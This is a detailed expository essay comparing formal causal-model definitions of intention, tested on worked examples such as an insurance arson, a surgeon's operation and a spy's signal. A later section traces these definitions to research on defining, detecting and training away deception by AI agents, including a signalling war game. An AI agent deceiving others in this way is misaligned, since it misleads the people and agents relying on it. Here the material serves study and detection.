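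The paper's preprint misprints clause (c), putting the same value on both sides of the inequality. Read literally, the clause would always hold, and the doctor would intend the death as well as the cure. The explanation after the formula makes the meaning clear by describing *o* as the value with the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. Ashton accordingly writes the clause with two different values, as do Hammond and colleagues.

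Choosing the best value in this way fixes a flaw in the 2015 definition, whose best foreseen outcome could change when the same amount was added to every utility. In the case that exposed the flaw, the insurer pays with probability 0.3. Setting the fire has an expected utility of 15, and doing nothing while keeping the payment as the fire would leave it has an expected utility of 30, so Bob intends to affect the payment. With the fire lit, the expected utility is 85 if the insurer is forced to pay and −15 if it is forced to refuse. Adding 100 to every utility changes these four figures to 115, 130, 185 and 85. The comparisons come out the same because each is between two expected utilities, and both rise by 100.

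The drawback of this repair is that an agent can intend only the best value. Ashton calls this "quite extreme" for situations where a merely good outcome would have been enough, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves prefer the word "hopes" when the outcome is unlikely.

### Whether clause (c) holds the action fixed

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's models, the agent's action is a variable like any other, and a background factor determines which action the agent takes. Clause (c) forces *O* to a value but does not fix the action, so its expected utilities can average over both settings in which the agent does *a* and settings in which it does something else. Ward and colleagues adapt the definition to influence diagrams and calculate both sides of the comparison with the agent's policy held fixed.

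The two versions usually agree. For example, a cure is worth 100 more than a death whether or not anyone operates, so the doctor's probability of operating doesn't matter. The versions can disagree when the agent's preference between two values depends on its action.

Suppose the insurer compensates Bob either with 100 in cash or by building him a new garage, each with probability 0.5. He values the new garage at 110 if the old one has burned down and at 90 if it is still standing. The expected value of the fire to him is 50 + 55 − 15 = 90. If he did nothing and still received whatever compensation the fire would have brought, he could expect 50 + 45 = 95, which is more than 90, so he intends to affect the compensation. Ward and colleagues' version then compares the two kinds of compensation with the fire held fixed. The new garage is worth 110 − 15 = 95 and the cash 100 − 15 = 85, so Bob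 intends to bring about the new garage.

Now suppose the model gave Bob only a 20% chance of lighting the fire in the first place. The original clause averages over both actions:

Cash: 100 − 0.2 × 15 = 97

New garage: 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 15 = 91

On this version, he intends to bring about the cash. That is hard to defend, because he did light the fire, and someone whose garage has just burned down would, given these numbers, prefer a new one. The probability that he would light it shouldn't affect his purpose in lighting it. We can get the same answer from the original clause by giving the chosen action a probability of 1, which may be what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had in mind. But they describe the probabilities as those before the agent acts, so it seems safer to hold the action fixed explicitly.

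### How hard the definition is to compute

The time needed to check Definition 4.1 grows polynomially with the number of settings and actions, since we only have to compute the expected utility of each action and compare them. The number of settings can itself be large, because it doubles with every two-valued background factor we add.

The search for minimal sets is harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends to bring about an outcome is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains problems that ask whether there is some object such that every object of another kind passes a quick check. Here the first object is the set *O*′, and the others are the smaller sets within it, which must all fail the guarantee test. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and computer scientists generally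 expect such problems to be infeasible to solve for large inputs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base their conjecture on the problem's resemblance to deciding whether an action is part of the cause of an outcome, which has the same structure and is known to be complete for this class.

The problem may be manageable in practice. If *O*′ never has more than *k* members, for some fixed *k*, the computation time is polynomial, of degree *k*, in the number of variables and actions. A model with 20 outcome variables has 1,048,576 possible sets, but only 1,351 have three members or fewer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a small *k* is realistic because few outcomes usually matter to an agent's utility.

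A long chain of means doesn't require a larger *k*, since each link can satisfy the definition by itself, as the burning of the garage does. A larger *k* is necessary when the agent has more reasons than it needs, so that it would still act if a few of them no longer depended on its action. This shouldn't be a serious obstacle for a person with a handful of motives, but it could become one for an agent whose action has hundreds of small benefits that together far outweigh its drawbacks.

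### The case for the definition

The definition's main advantage is that it adds only the reference set to an ordinary theory of choice. We predict that Bob will light the fire by comparing expected utilities, using what he believes about the fire's effects and how much he values them. To find out what he lit it for, we repeat the comparison with some of the variables fixed. To find out which value of a variable he wanted, we repeat it with different values forced. Someone who disagrees with the result can dispute a particular probability, utility or equation in the model.

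Older formal work generally needed more information at the outset. According to Ward and colleagues, the belief-desire-intention frameworks long used to model artificial agents usually treat intention as primitive, so someone has to specify first what the agent intends. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque did define intention, in an influential logic from 1990. Roughly, an agent in their logic intends a goal if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will achieve the goal, and didn't previously intend the opposite. But their logic starts from the agent's goals and, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out, doesn't include utilities and can't express counterfactuals. It can't represent Bob giving up the fire once the money is guaranteed, or minding about the car a little but not enough to change his decision. Unlike the 2018 definition, it does cover how an agent stays committed to a plan over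 time.

The main problem with relying on utilities, as Ashton pointed out, is that the definition needs them even for impossible combinations of events. His objection is stronger than his own example suggests. Suppose the plane's owner values a payout at 100 if the plane has really exploded and at 0 otherwise, with the other utilities as before. Guaranteeing the payout alone now makes not planting the bomb worth 1, so it fails. Guaranteeing the explosion still brings the payout and makes not planting the bomb worth 81, so it passes. Any set that contains both isn't minimal, because the explosion is enough. The definition therefore gives the absurd result that the owner intends to blow up the plane but not to collect the insurance.

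Ashton wonders whether utilities of this kind would put causal information into what should be a description of preferences, and they do seem to. The owner wants money, and money paid in error would be just as useful, so the payout should be worth 100 with or without an explosion. With that utility, the payout meets the definition by itself. The objection shows that we have to separate what an agent values from how it expects to get it, which is harder in less familiar cases.

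The definition also has the advantage that intending a result doesn't depend on achieving it. Definition 4.8 formally refers to the actual setting, but none of its clauses uses it, so what the agent intends to bring about is the same however things turn out. The doctor intended a cure whether or not the patient survived, and a bomber whose bomb fails to explode intended the deaths he was hoping for. Ashton notes that this suits a legal system that punishes failed attempts, and also a machine that must plan in advance not to intend certain results, since it can't wait to see whether they occur. Ward and colleagues list requirements for an algorithmic definition of intent, including that intent not depend on success and that an intended result need only be foreseeable, not likely. They hold that the 2018 definitions fall short of some requirements that their own meets, but Definition 4.8 meets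 these two. It meets the second because clause (b) accepts any result with a positive probability.

Only Definition 4.1 applies to actions the agent has already taken. The other two can guide an agent that is still deciding, so Definition 4.8 gives the same result in every setting. Under that definition, even if lightning would have burned down the garage on some nights anyway, Bob intends to bring about the payment on those nights as much as on the others.

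## Ward and colleagues' definition by guaranteed outcomes in particular settings

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Bob *intentionally causes* the payment on an ordinary night, but not on a night when lightning would have burned down the garage anyway. The definition applies to the value a variable takes in one particular setting, so an agent following the same policy can intentionally cause an outcome on one occasion but not on another. Ward and colleagues reach the formal definition through three informal ones, each correcting the one before.

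### Why a bare guarantee is not enough

Under Definition 1, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action also caused it would make that action just as good as the one the agent chose. This gives the right answer for the plain garage fire, where Bob is certain of everything. It fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the guarantee can make the other action better than the chosen one would have been.

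Suppose a student takes an evening shift for pay that is worth 5 to her. Passing tomorrow's exam is worth 10, and missing revision to work cuts her chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.2. She takes the shift because it is worth 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7, while staying at home is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If we guarantee that she passes if she stays at home, staying is worth 10, which is more than 7. Under Definition 1, she therefore took the shift in order to pass the exam, even though it made her less likely to pass.

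We could guarantee the pass whichever action she takes. The shift is then worth 15 and staying at home 10, so she still goes to work and the pass no longer counts as intended. But this version fails for someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.5. Carrying it has a disutility of 1 and getting soaked a disutility of 10, so carrying it is worth −1 and leaving it at home is worth −5. If we guarantee dry weather, carrying it is still worth −1 but leaving it at home is worth 0, so she would leave it at home. Either version of the guarantee therefore implies that she carried the umbrella in order to keep the weather dry.

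Both mistakes disappear if we evaluate the other action with the outcome fixed, in each setting, as it would have been under the chosen action. A student who stays at home but passes only when she would have passed after the shift can expect 2, less than 7. If we fix her pay in the same way, staying at home is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so she took the shift for the pay. The weather is the same with or without an umbrella, so fixing it leaves the value of going without one at −5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already used this nested counterfactual, and Ward and colleagues build their formal definition on it.

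### Adding further outcomes and settings

Definition 2 allows for agents with several reasons. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Under this definition, as in the 2018 one, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a minimal set that passes the guarantee test.

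They give no numbers, so suppose each benefit is worth 4, parting with the money has a disutility of 5, and Alice doesn't care about the newsletter. Giving brings all three benefits, so it is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping the money is worth 4 if we guarantee one benefit and 8 if we guarantee two, so each pair of benefits is a minimal set, and every benefit belongs to some pair. The newsletter is in no minimal set, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it.

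Definition 3 adds the settings in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome. For example, a spy in the enemy's navy knows whether a minefield lies east or west of some submarines, and signals a direction to lead them into it. He intentionally causes them to go east in settings where the mines are to the east, and west where they are to the west. Sometimes, though, the signal gets lost and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then happen to sail into the mines, the spy wanted that result but didn't intentionally cause it, because they would have gone the same way whatever he signalled.

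To get this result, Definition 3 guarantees outcomes only in a chosen set of settings, and requires that set to be as small as possible too. The formal tool for this is a *contextual intervention* (Definition 5), which replaces a variable's equation in some settings and leaves it alone in the rest. If *w* is the chosen set of settings, the intervention used here gives the variable *Y* the following value:

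- in a setting that belongs to *w*, the value *Y* would have had under the agent's actual policy
- in any other setting, whatever *Y*'s own equation gives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version corresponds to putting every setting in *w*.

To check the spy example with invented numbers, suppose each location has probability 0.5, the signal arrives with probability 0.8, and the spy's utility is 1 if the submarines enter the minefield and 0 otherwise. Signalling the true location has expected utility 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and always signalling east has 0.5. Suppose we then fix the submarines' course as accurate signalling would have set it, but only in the settings where the mines are to the west and the signal arrives. These settings have a total probability of 0.4, so the expected utility of always signalling east rises to 0.9, which makes it just as good. If we leave out any of them, it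 stays below 0.9. Adding settings where the signal gets lost changes nothing, because the submarines' course there doesn't depend on the signal. The minimal set therefore contains only settings in which the spy's signal sent the submarines west. Comparing his policy with always signalling west gives the corresponding set for the east.

### Definition 6 on the garage fire

We can now state the full definition. Let π be the agent's policy, *O* the variable or variables we are asking about, and *e* a setting. The agent intentionally causes the value that *O* takes in *e* if:

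1. there is a set of variables **Y** that includes *O*, and for each variable in **Y** a set of settings *w*, such that *e* belongs to the set of settings for each variable in *O*,
2. for at least one policy in the reference set, EU(π) ≤ EU(that policy, with each variable in **Y** fixed as π would leave it in its own set of settings), and
3. no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the second condition.

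The first condition lets an outcome count as part of a larger group of reasons and lets different outcomes matter in different settings. The second is the guarantee test. The third excludes side effects, as before, and also excludes settings in which the agent made no difference.

The plain garage fire has only one setting, so the comparisons are the same as in the 2018 definition, and Bob intentionally causes the payment but not the destruction of the car. The definition becomes more interesting when the insurer pays with probability 0.3. The fire is then worth 15, and doing nothing is worth the following amounts:

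| What we fix as the fire would leave it | Doing nothing is worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The payment, only where the insurer pays | 30 |
| The payment, only where the insurer refuses | 0 |
| The payment, in both settings | 30 |
| The destruction of the car, in both settings | −5 |

The smallest choice that reaches 15 is the payment in the setting where the insurer pays. So if the money comes, Bob intentionally caused it. If the insurer refuses, he didn't intentionally cause the refusal, because he would also have received nothing without a fire. For the same reason, the patient's death in the lung operation isn't intentionally caused. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need a separate clause about the best value to reach a similar result about Bob.

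It follows that nobody can intentionally cause a result that doesn't happen. Yet Ward and colleagues list independence from success among the requirements their definition meets, because they hold that intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality. Their claim is fair if we look beyond the actual setting. A bomber whose bomb fails didn't intentionally cause any deaths, but his model includes settings in which the bomb explodes and he intentionally causes deaths. We can use those settings to describe what he was trying to do.

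The minimality condition on settings has a less welcome effect. In the version where Bob is certain to be paid, suppose that one clerk handles nine claims in ten, a colleague handles the rest, and both always pay. Fixing the payment only where the first clerk handles the claim makes doing nothing worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, which already beats 85. The setting with the second clerk isn't needed, and fixing the payment there alone gives only 10. So if the second clerk happens to handle the claim, Bob didn't intentionally cause the payment, although he did the same thing for the same money. With a 50–50 split, fixing the payment in one setting would give only 50, so both settings would be necessary, and Bob would intentionally cause the payment whichever clerk handled the claim.

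It is hard to believe that Bob's intentions depend on the office rota. Leaving the clerks out of the model solves the problem, but then the verdict depends on whether the modeller includes an irrelevant detail. A better repair might be to drop a setting only if fixing the outcome there does not improve the alternative. That would still exclude the refusal and the lightning but keep the second clerk.

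### Results about the definition

Ward and colleagues prove or sketch several results that relate intentional causing to older ideas. The theorem and definition numbers here are the preprint's. In the conference proceedings, Theorem 7 is Theorem 10 and Definition 13 is Definition 8.

According to Proposition 9, if an agent intends to affect *O* in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, then there is at least one setting in which the agent intentionally causes the value of *O*. The proof sketch starts from a minimal set of variables, fixed in every setting, and removes settings one at a time for as long as possible. At least one setting must remain for each variable, according to the sketch, because otherwise the original set wouldn't have been minimal.

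This last step doesn't always work. Suppose a builder takes a job for a fee worth 6 and a stake in the finished building. The stake will be worth 24 or −12 to her, with equal probability, and the work has a disutility of 2. The job is worth 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 and turning it down is worth 0. If we fix only the fee or only the stake in every setting, turning the job down is worth 6. If we fix both, it is worth 12, so she intends to affect both. But a contextual intervention can fix the stake only where it turns out well, which makes turning the job down worth 12. The stake is now enough without the fee, and no minimal choice includes the fee. By Definition 6 she never intentionally causes the payment of her fee, which contradicts the proposition.

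The flaw is that the original set was minimal only when every variable kept its values in every setting. Fixing the stake in every setting includes the bad settings, which count against it. Without those settings, the stake passes on its own. For a single variable, the proposition holds if fixing an outcome in more settings never makes the alternative worse, as with the payment in the garage fire.

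The converse of the proposition can also fail, for a similar reason. Suppose the exam is on one of three topics. With probability 0.2 it is on a topic that a colleague explains to the student during the shift, and she passes only if she goes to work. With probability 0.5 it is on a topic she would have revised, and she passes only if she stays at home. Otherwise she fails either way. Her chances of passing are the same as before, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition still implies that she didn't intend to affect the exam result. But if we fix the pass only where the colleague's topic comes up, staying at home is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 7, which ties with going to work, and a tie is enough for Definition 6 to imply that she intentionally causes the pass in that setting. A defender could reply that the shift did get her through the exam in that setting, and that the chance of this was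 a small reason to take it. Still, she took the shift in spite of the exam, and this part of the definition counts the favourable settings without weighing the unfavourable ones against them.

By Theorem 7, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Actual causation is a relation between particular events. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and a different decision would have changed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables held at their actual values. The proof shows that a different decision would have changed the outcome even without holding other variables fixed. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in that setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so the setting wouldn't belong to a minimal set.

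This gives Corollary 8, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome in a setting where every policy would have produced it. The corollary covers the lightning nights and also one of Ward and colleagues' own cases, in which a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, so the recommendation algorithm gets watch time whatever it recommends. Ward and colleagues prove both results only for *Markovian* models, in which each variable has its own separate background factor. They also consider only one outcome at a time, so an apparent counterexample can arise when we fix other outcomes alongside it.

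They also show that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if arrows lead from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Earlier work on influence diagrams uses the same condition to identify possible instrumental goals.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

To apply Definition 6, we have to know what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, Definition 13, for which we only need to know what the agent would do under various interventions. This information is given by a *policy oracle*, a function that takes an intervention on the model and returns the policy the agent would adopt. The agent behaviourally intends to cause an outcome in a setting if it would adopt a different policy once that outcome, possibly together with others, was fixed at the value it has under the current policy. The same minimality conditions apply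 as before, but the definition doesn't mention utilities or a reference set.

If we arrange for Bob to receive the insurance money without a fire and he puts the matches away, this is evidence that he intended to get the money. If we arrange for Alice's car to be destroyed without a fire and Bob still lights one, he didn't intend to destroy the car.

Theorem 14 states that the two definitions agree under two assumptions:

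1. The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention.
2. It chooses its policy over an alternative only if the policy is strictly better.

The proof uses the fact that the nested counterfactual, which fixes outcomes at the values a policy would give them anyway, doesn't change the value of that policy. An agent that switches policies under this intervention must therefore have found an alternative at least as good as its original policy, as the second condition of Definition 6 requires.

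The theorem's second assumption is that Bob does nothing when that is as good as lighting the fire. Suppose the garage were far from anyone's car and lighting the fire took no trouble or risk. Lighting it would be worth 100, and so would doing nothing with the payment fixed. Definition 6 accepts a tie, so Bob intentionally causes the payment. But if he tended to carry on with his current plan whenever two options were equally good, we would see no change in his behaviour.

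Robust optimality is the more demanding assumption. The observer intervenes in the real world, while Bob's intentions depend on the world as he believes it to be. If his insurance has lapsed without his knowledge, the fire brings him no money. Fixing the payment at zero therefore changes nothing, and he still lights the fire. The behavioural test then does not detect his intention to collect the money, which Definition 6 identifies in Bob's own model. A robustly optimal Bob would behave as if he knew that the policy had lapsed, and would not light the fire. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which adapts well enough to interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model, so such an agent's model should nearly match the real one.

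The theorem also seems to need a third assumption, that the reference set contains every policy the agent might switch to. Suppose Bob can stage the flood, worth 70, and we compare the fire only with the flood. By Definition 6 he doesn't intentionally cause the payment, since the flood brings it too. But if we fix the payment, he does nothing, because doing nothing is now worth 100. The behavioural test therefore implies that he intended the payment.

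Ward and colleagues deliberately made the behavioural definition cover a very wide range of systems. A thermostat would switch the heating off if we kept the room at 20 degrees by other means, so it behaviourally intends to warm the room. But they think that the better we can model a system as maximising utility, the more appropriate it is to attribute intentions to it. They consider GPT-4 close enough to a utility maximiser to try the test on it.

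### Origins in a definition of deception

This account of intention began as part of a definition of deception. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli used influence diagrams with several agents to define deception for agents that learn. Hammond and colleagues had already adapted the 2018 definition of intention to the same kind of model. Later in 2023, Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Tom Everitt published a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*.

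*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates the definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first agent doesn't believe it. Without the condition on intention, people who mislead others by accident would count as deceiving them. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* already tested for intention by whether guaranteeing the outcome would make an alternative policy equally good.

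Starace and colleagues restate this definition as a looser practical test, asking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome "were guaranteed to occur regardless". Taken literally, this is the bare guarantee, under which someone who carries an umbrella counts as intending to keep the weather dry. But they also report the 2023 paper's Proposition 3.5, that an agent cannot intentionally cause what it cannot influence, which rules out the umbrella case.

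*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. An attacker sees whether the defender holds its ground or retreats, and wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for holding if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium the defender always holds, and the attacker would attack only if the defender retreated.

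Always holding is worth 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 to the defender. The honest policy, which is to retreat when weak, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the attacker then attacks every weak defender. If we fix the attacker's decision to what it would be under always holding, the honest policy is worth 3, more than always holding, so the defender intends to prevent an attack. Sahbane and colleagues conclude only this, but Definition 6 also identifies the settings in which the defender intends it. A strong defender is not attacked under either policy, so only the setting with a weak defender belongs to the minimal set. The defender therefore intentionally causes the attacker to hold back only when the defender is weak, which is also the only time the attacker has a false belief about the defender's strength.

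The 2024 paper keeps this test but treats intention as a subject in its own right. Its models have a single decision, and Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions for future work, although their appendix still writes the 2018 definition with policies for two agents, *i* and *j*. The 2023 paper's Theorem 3.6 on actual causation becomes Theorem 7, and its proposition about outcomes the agent cannot influence becomes a corollary of that theorem. Sahbane and colleagues describe the 2023 definitions of belief and intention as referring only to what agents do. The main 2024 definition of intention refers instead to the agent's own model and utilities, and a separate behavioural definition matches it under stated assumptions.

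### The case for judging intentions setting by setting

The main reason to accept the extra machinery is that we often want to judge a particular event. In the war game, we want to know whether the defender deceived the attacker on this occasion, and a strong defender that holds its ground has not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition applies to the policy as a whole, so we would have to add a separate test of whether the policy made any difference this time. Definition 6 includes that test, and under it the agent acts intentionally in the same settings that explain why it chose its policy.

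Ward and colleagues' definition also keeps the 2018 definition's advantages over prevention tests and the best foreseen outcome, and it avoids one of the 2018 definition's drawbacks. It has no clause that selects the best possible value, so a merely good result can count as intended if it helped make the policy worth choosing.

The definition is precise enough to run on a computer, at least for small models. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every setting and checks whether one agent deceives another, with the 2023 test of intention as one of its steps. They used it while training the signalling agent, which could adopt a better policy only if the program found no deception in it compared with a policy already known to be safe. The agent learned the best honest policy both in the war game and in a second game, where it could gain only by influencing the other player's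 bets. A rival method, which removes the agent's influence on the other player during training, also prevented deception in both games, but it left the agent with nothing to learn in the second. Sahbane and colleagues expect their program to become intractable in larger games because it has to check every setting.

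## Results that depend on chance

An uncertain action can have more than one good result, and the definitions then disagree about which of them the agent intends. Suppose a surgeon's patient will die without an operation. With it, he has a 0.05 chance of a full cure, a 0.60 chance of a ten-year remission and a 0.35 chance of dying. The surgeon values these results at 10, 8 and 0, and operating has a disutility of 1 for her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a similar doctor, who hopes for a cure but might also be happy with ten years of remission. They give no utilities, so the numbers here are invented.

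Operating is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.60 × 8 − 1 = 4.3 and not operating is worth 0, so she operates. It seems natural to say she is trying for a cure or, failing that, a remission. With these numbers, none of the formal definitions gives that answer.

### The operation under each definition

Under the 2018 definition, we first check whether the surgeon intends to affect the patient's fate at all. If she didn't operate but the patient fared in each setting as he would have after the operation, she could expect 0.5 + 4.8 = 5.3. That beats 4.3, and with nothing fixed, not operating is worth only 0, so she does intend to affect his fate. To find out which result she intends to bring about, we force each one in turn while she operates:

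Cure: 10 − 1 = 9

Remission: 8 − 1 = 7

Death: 0 − 1 = −1

Only the best value counts, so she intends the cure and not the remission.

The probability of the cure makes no difference here unless it is zero. If it were one in a million, the operation would be worth about 3.8, almost all of it from the remission, and she would still intend only the cure. If she then learned that a cure was impossible, she would start to intend the remission. It is hard to see how losing a one-in-a-million chance could change her reason for operating. Ward and colleagues make the same general complaint, that under this definition an agent may not intend the outcomes that were intuitively its reasons for acting.

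Their own Definition 6 depends on the settings. Suppose there is one setting for each result, so that the background factors determine in advance whether the operation would lead to a cure, a remission or death. We then look for the smallest group of settings in which fixing the patient's outcome would make not operating worth at least 4.3.

| Where we fix the result as the operation would leave it | Not operating is worth |
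|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 |
| Only where the operation cures | 0.5 |
| Only where it brings a remission | 4.8 |
| Only where the patient dies anyway | 0 |
| Where it cures or brings a remission | 5.3 |

The remission setting is enough on its own and the cure setting isn't, so the only minimal group contains just the remission. If the patient goes into remission, the surgeon intentionally caused it. If he is cured, she didn't intentionally cause the cure, even though she prefers it to remission.

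This changes with the disutility of operating. If the disutility were 0.3, the operation would be worth 5.0. The remission setting, at 4.8, would no longer be enough, but the two good settings together, at 5.3, would be, so she would intentionally cause whichever good result came about. If the disutility were 5, the operation would be worth 0.3. Each good setting would then be enough by itself, and she would again intentionally cause whichever good result came about.

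This pattern has some logic. At 0.3, the surgeon would operate for either good result alone. At 5, she would not operate unless both were possible, since the remission alone would leave her at 4.8 − 5 = −0.2. At 1, the remission is enough to justify the operation and the cure isn't, so the chance of a cure makes no difference to her decision. A defender of Definition 6 could therefore say that it identifies the results that mattered. But it is odd that making the operation slightly easier for the surgeon changes whether she intended to cure her patient.

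Both versions of the 2015 definition start from the best foreseen outcome, the one with the highest product of utility and probability. The product is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 for the cure, 7 × 0.60 = 4.2 for the remission, and −1 × 0.35 = −0.35 for death. The remission has the highest product, so only it can count as intended.

In Ashton's version, we then rule out the remission and rescale the other probabilities. A cure now has probability 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 and death has 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. Operating is worth 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, which is better than 0, so the surgeon would still operate and doesn't intend the remission. She therefore intends none of the operation's results, though she does intend to operate, because losing that option would leave her 4.3 worse off.

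The rescaling causes the problem because it more than doubles the chance of a cure. If we instead replace the remission with death, the outcome without an operation, then operating is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. She would not operate, so the remission counts as intended. This repaired test agrees with Definition 6 at all three disutilities if we also test groups of results instead of one at a time and don't restrict them to the best foreseen outcome, as we would expect when utilities are additive.

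Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' original wording refers to removing nodes. If we delete the patient's fate and its utility, operating is worth −1 and the surgeon would not operate. The deleted node had the value *remission* in the best foreseen outcome, so she intends the remission. But this result also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If we subtract 10 from every utility, the cure has the highest product, at −0.05, and she intends the cure instead.

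With the original scale, the results are as follows.

| Disutility of operating | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation is worth | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Intends to bring about (2018) | Cure | Cure | Cure |
| Intentionally causes (2024), one setting per result | Cure and remission | Remission | Cure and remission |
| 2015 definition, patient's fate deleted | Remission | Remission | Remission |
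| 2015 definition, foreseen result ruled out and the rest rescaled | Neither | Neither | Remission |

### Dividing chance into settings

The entries for Definition 6 are based on the assumption that all remissions belong to a single setting. Suppose we split this setting into six, each with probability 0.1. This changes nothing that matters to the surgeon, since the chance of a remission is still 0.60 and its utility is still 8.

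With a disutility of 1, the operation is still worth 4.3. Fixing the remission in one of the six settings adds 0.8 to the value of not operating, so fixing it in five adds 4.0, which is too little. Adding the cure setting brings the total to 4.5, which is enough. This group is minimal, because it is worth 4.0 without the cure and 3.7 without one of the remissions. The surgeon therefore intentionally causes the cure after all. Splitting the remission into two, three or four equal settings wouldn't have changed the original answer, but splitting it into five or more does.

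An irrelevant variable can cause such a split. If we add a variable for the roll of a die in another room, with its own background factor, every setting in the model splits into six. Five of the remission settings are together worth 4.0, and each of the six cure settings is worth about 0.083, so five remissions and four cures come to about 4.33. Leaving out any one of these nine settings brings the total below 4.3. With the die in the model, the surgeon therefore counts as intentionally causing the cure.

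We could try to avoid this with a natural division, such as merging any settings that agree, for every available action, on everything the agent cares about. This would remove the die and the two insurance clerks who made a difference to Bob's intentions. But "ten-year remission" is a rough description. Suppose it covers six different lengths of remission, each with probability 0.1, and the surgeon values them at slightly different amounts between 7.5 and 8.5, averaging 8. She cares about these differences, so we can't merge the settings, and she again intends the cure. Whether she intends it would then depend on whether she slightly prefers eleven years to ten.

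The model could instead use the distinctions the agent draws, since it is meant to represent the agent's beliefs. This fits the definition better but gives strange results when two agents differ only in their knowledge of detail. A surgeon who had read about six subtypes of the tumour would intend the cure, and a colleague who hadn't read about them would not, even if they gave the patient the same odds and always made the same decisions.

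A third option is to divide more finely until all the favourable settings contribute equally. If we split the cure into five settings with probability 0.01 each and the remission into 48 with probability 0.0125 each, all 53 contribute 0.1. With a disutility of 1, any 43 of them form a minimal group. With a disutility of 0.3, a minimal group has 50 settings, and with a disutility of 5 it has 3. Since the favourable settings are interchangeable, each belongs to some minimal group, and the surgeon intentionally causes both good results whatever the disutility, as long as the operation is worth doing.

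So the situation itself doesn't seem to determine a natural division. The equal division comes closest, and its answer supports a version of the repair suggested for the insurance clerks that needs no division. We can keep the 2018 test for which variables the agent intends to affect. The agent then intends the value that the chosen action gives such a variable in every setting where fixing the variable at that value would make the alternative better. Fixing the patient's fate makes the alternative better where the operation cures him or brings a remission, but makes no difference where he dies anyway. The surgeon therefore intentionally causes a cure or a remission, but not a death. Splitting a setting into parts with the same consequences can't change this, because each part meets the condition if the whole does.

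The repair also deals with the case of the student who, under Definition 6, could intentionally cause a pass by taking an evening shift that made passing less likely. The exam now fails the test for variables, so we never test its individual settings. Side effects such as the destruction of Alice's car are excluded in the same way.

But we then lose the distinction between a result that mattered to the decision and one that was too unlikely to matter. To tell them apart, we can ask separately whether the agent would have acted for that result alone, or would have acted without it. These questions are useful, but their answers are better treated as facts about how important a reason was than as a test of whether the result was intended.

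The 2018 definition depends on how we divide values, but not on how we divide settings, because its expected utilities average over all settings. Suppose four cures in five leave the patient with a slight limp. If the model distinguishes cures with and without a limp, the surgeon intends only a cure without one, which has a probability of 0.01. Adding more details can make the intended result as specific and unlikely as we like.

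### Whether unlikely results can be intended

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent. One is that a directly intended result need only be foreseeable, not likely. He supports this with a case from the legal scholars Alexander and Kessler, the distant assassin, whose poor odds of success shouldn't excuse him.

Ward and colleagues hold that their definition meets this requirement because an intended outcome can have any probability above zero. This is true of the assassin. Suppose he values the death at 1,000, has a 0.01 chance of hitting his target, and assigns a disutility of 1 to taking the shot. Shooting has an expected utility of 9, while not shooting would have an expected utility of 10 if the target still died in every case where the shot would have killed him. So if he shoots and the target dies, by their definition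 he intentionally caused the death.

The definition does less well when there is another, likelier reason to act. With one setting for each result and a disutility of 1, the surgeon doesn't intend the cure when its probability is 0.05. If that probability rises to 0.15 and the chance of death falls to 0.25, the operation is worth 1.5 + 4.8 − 1 = 5.3. Taking away the remission alone would then no longer stop her from operating, so the cure becomes part of the minimal group. In general, she intends the cure only if its probability is above 0.1. She values the cure at 10 throughout, so at 0.05 only its low probability excludes it.

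The same arithmetic is more troubling if the results are harms. Suppose an attacker values a rival's death at 10, a serious injury at 8 and no harm at 0. The attack has a disutility of 1, and it has a 0.05 probability of killing the rival, a 0.60 probability of seriously injuring him and a 0.35 probability of leaving him unharmed. If the rival dies, Definition 6 implies that the attacker didn't intentionally cause the death, although it was the result he wanted most. Ashton's requirement was meant to prevent a result from counting as unintended just because it was unlikely.

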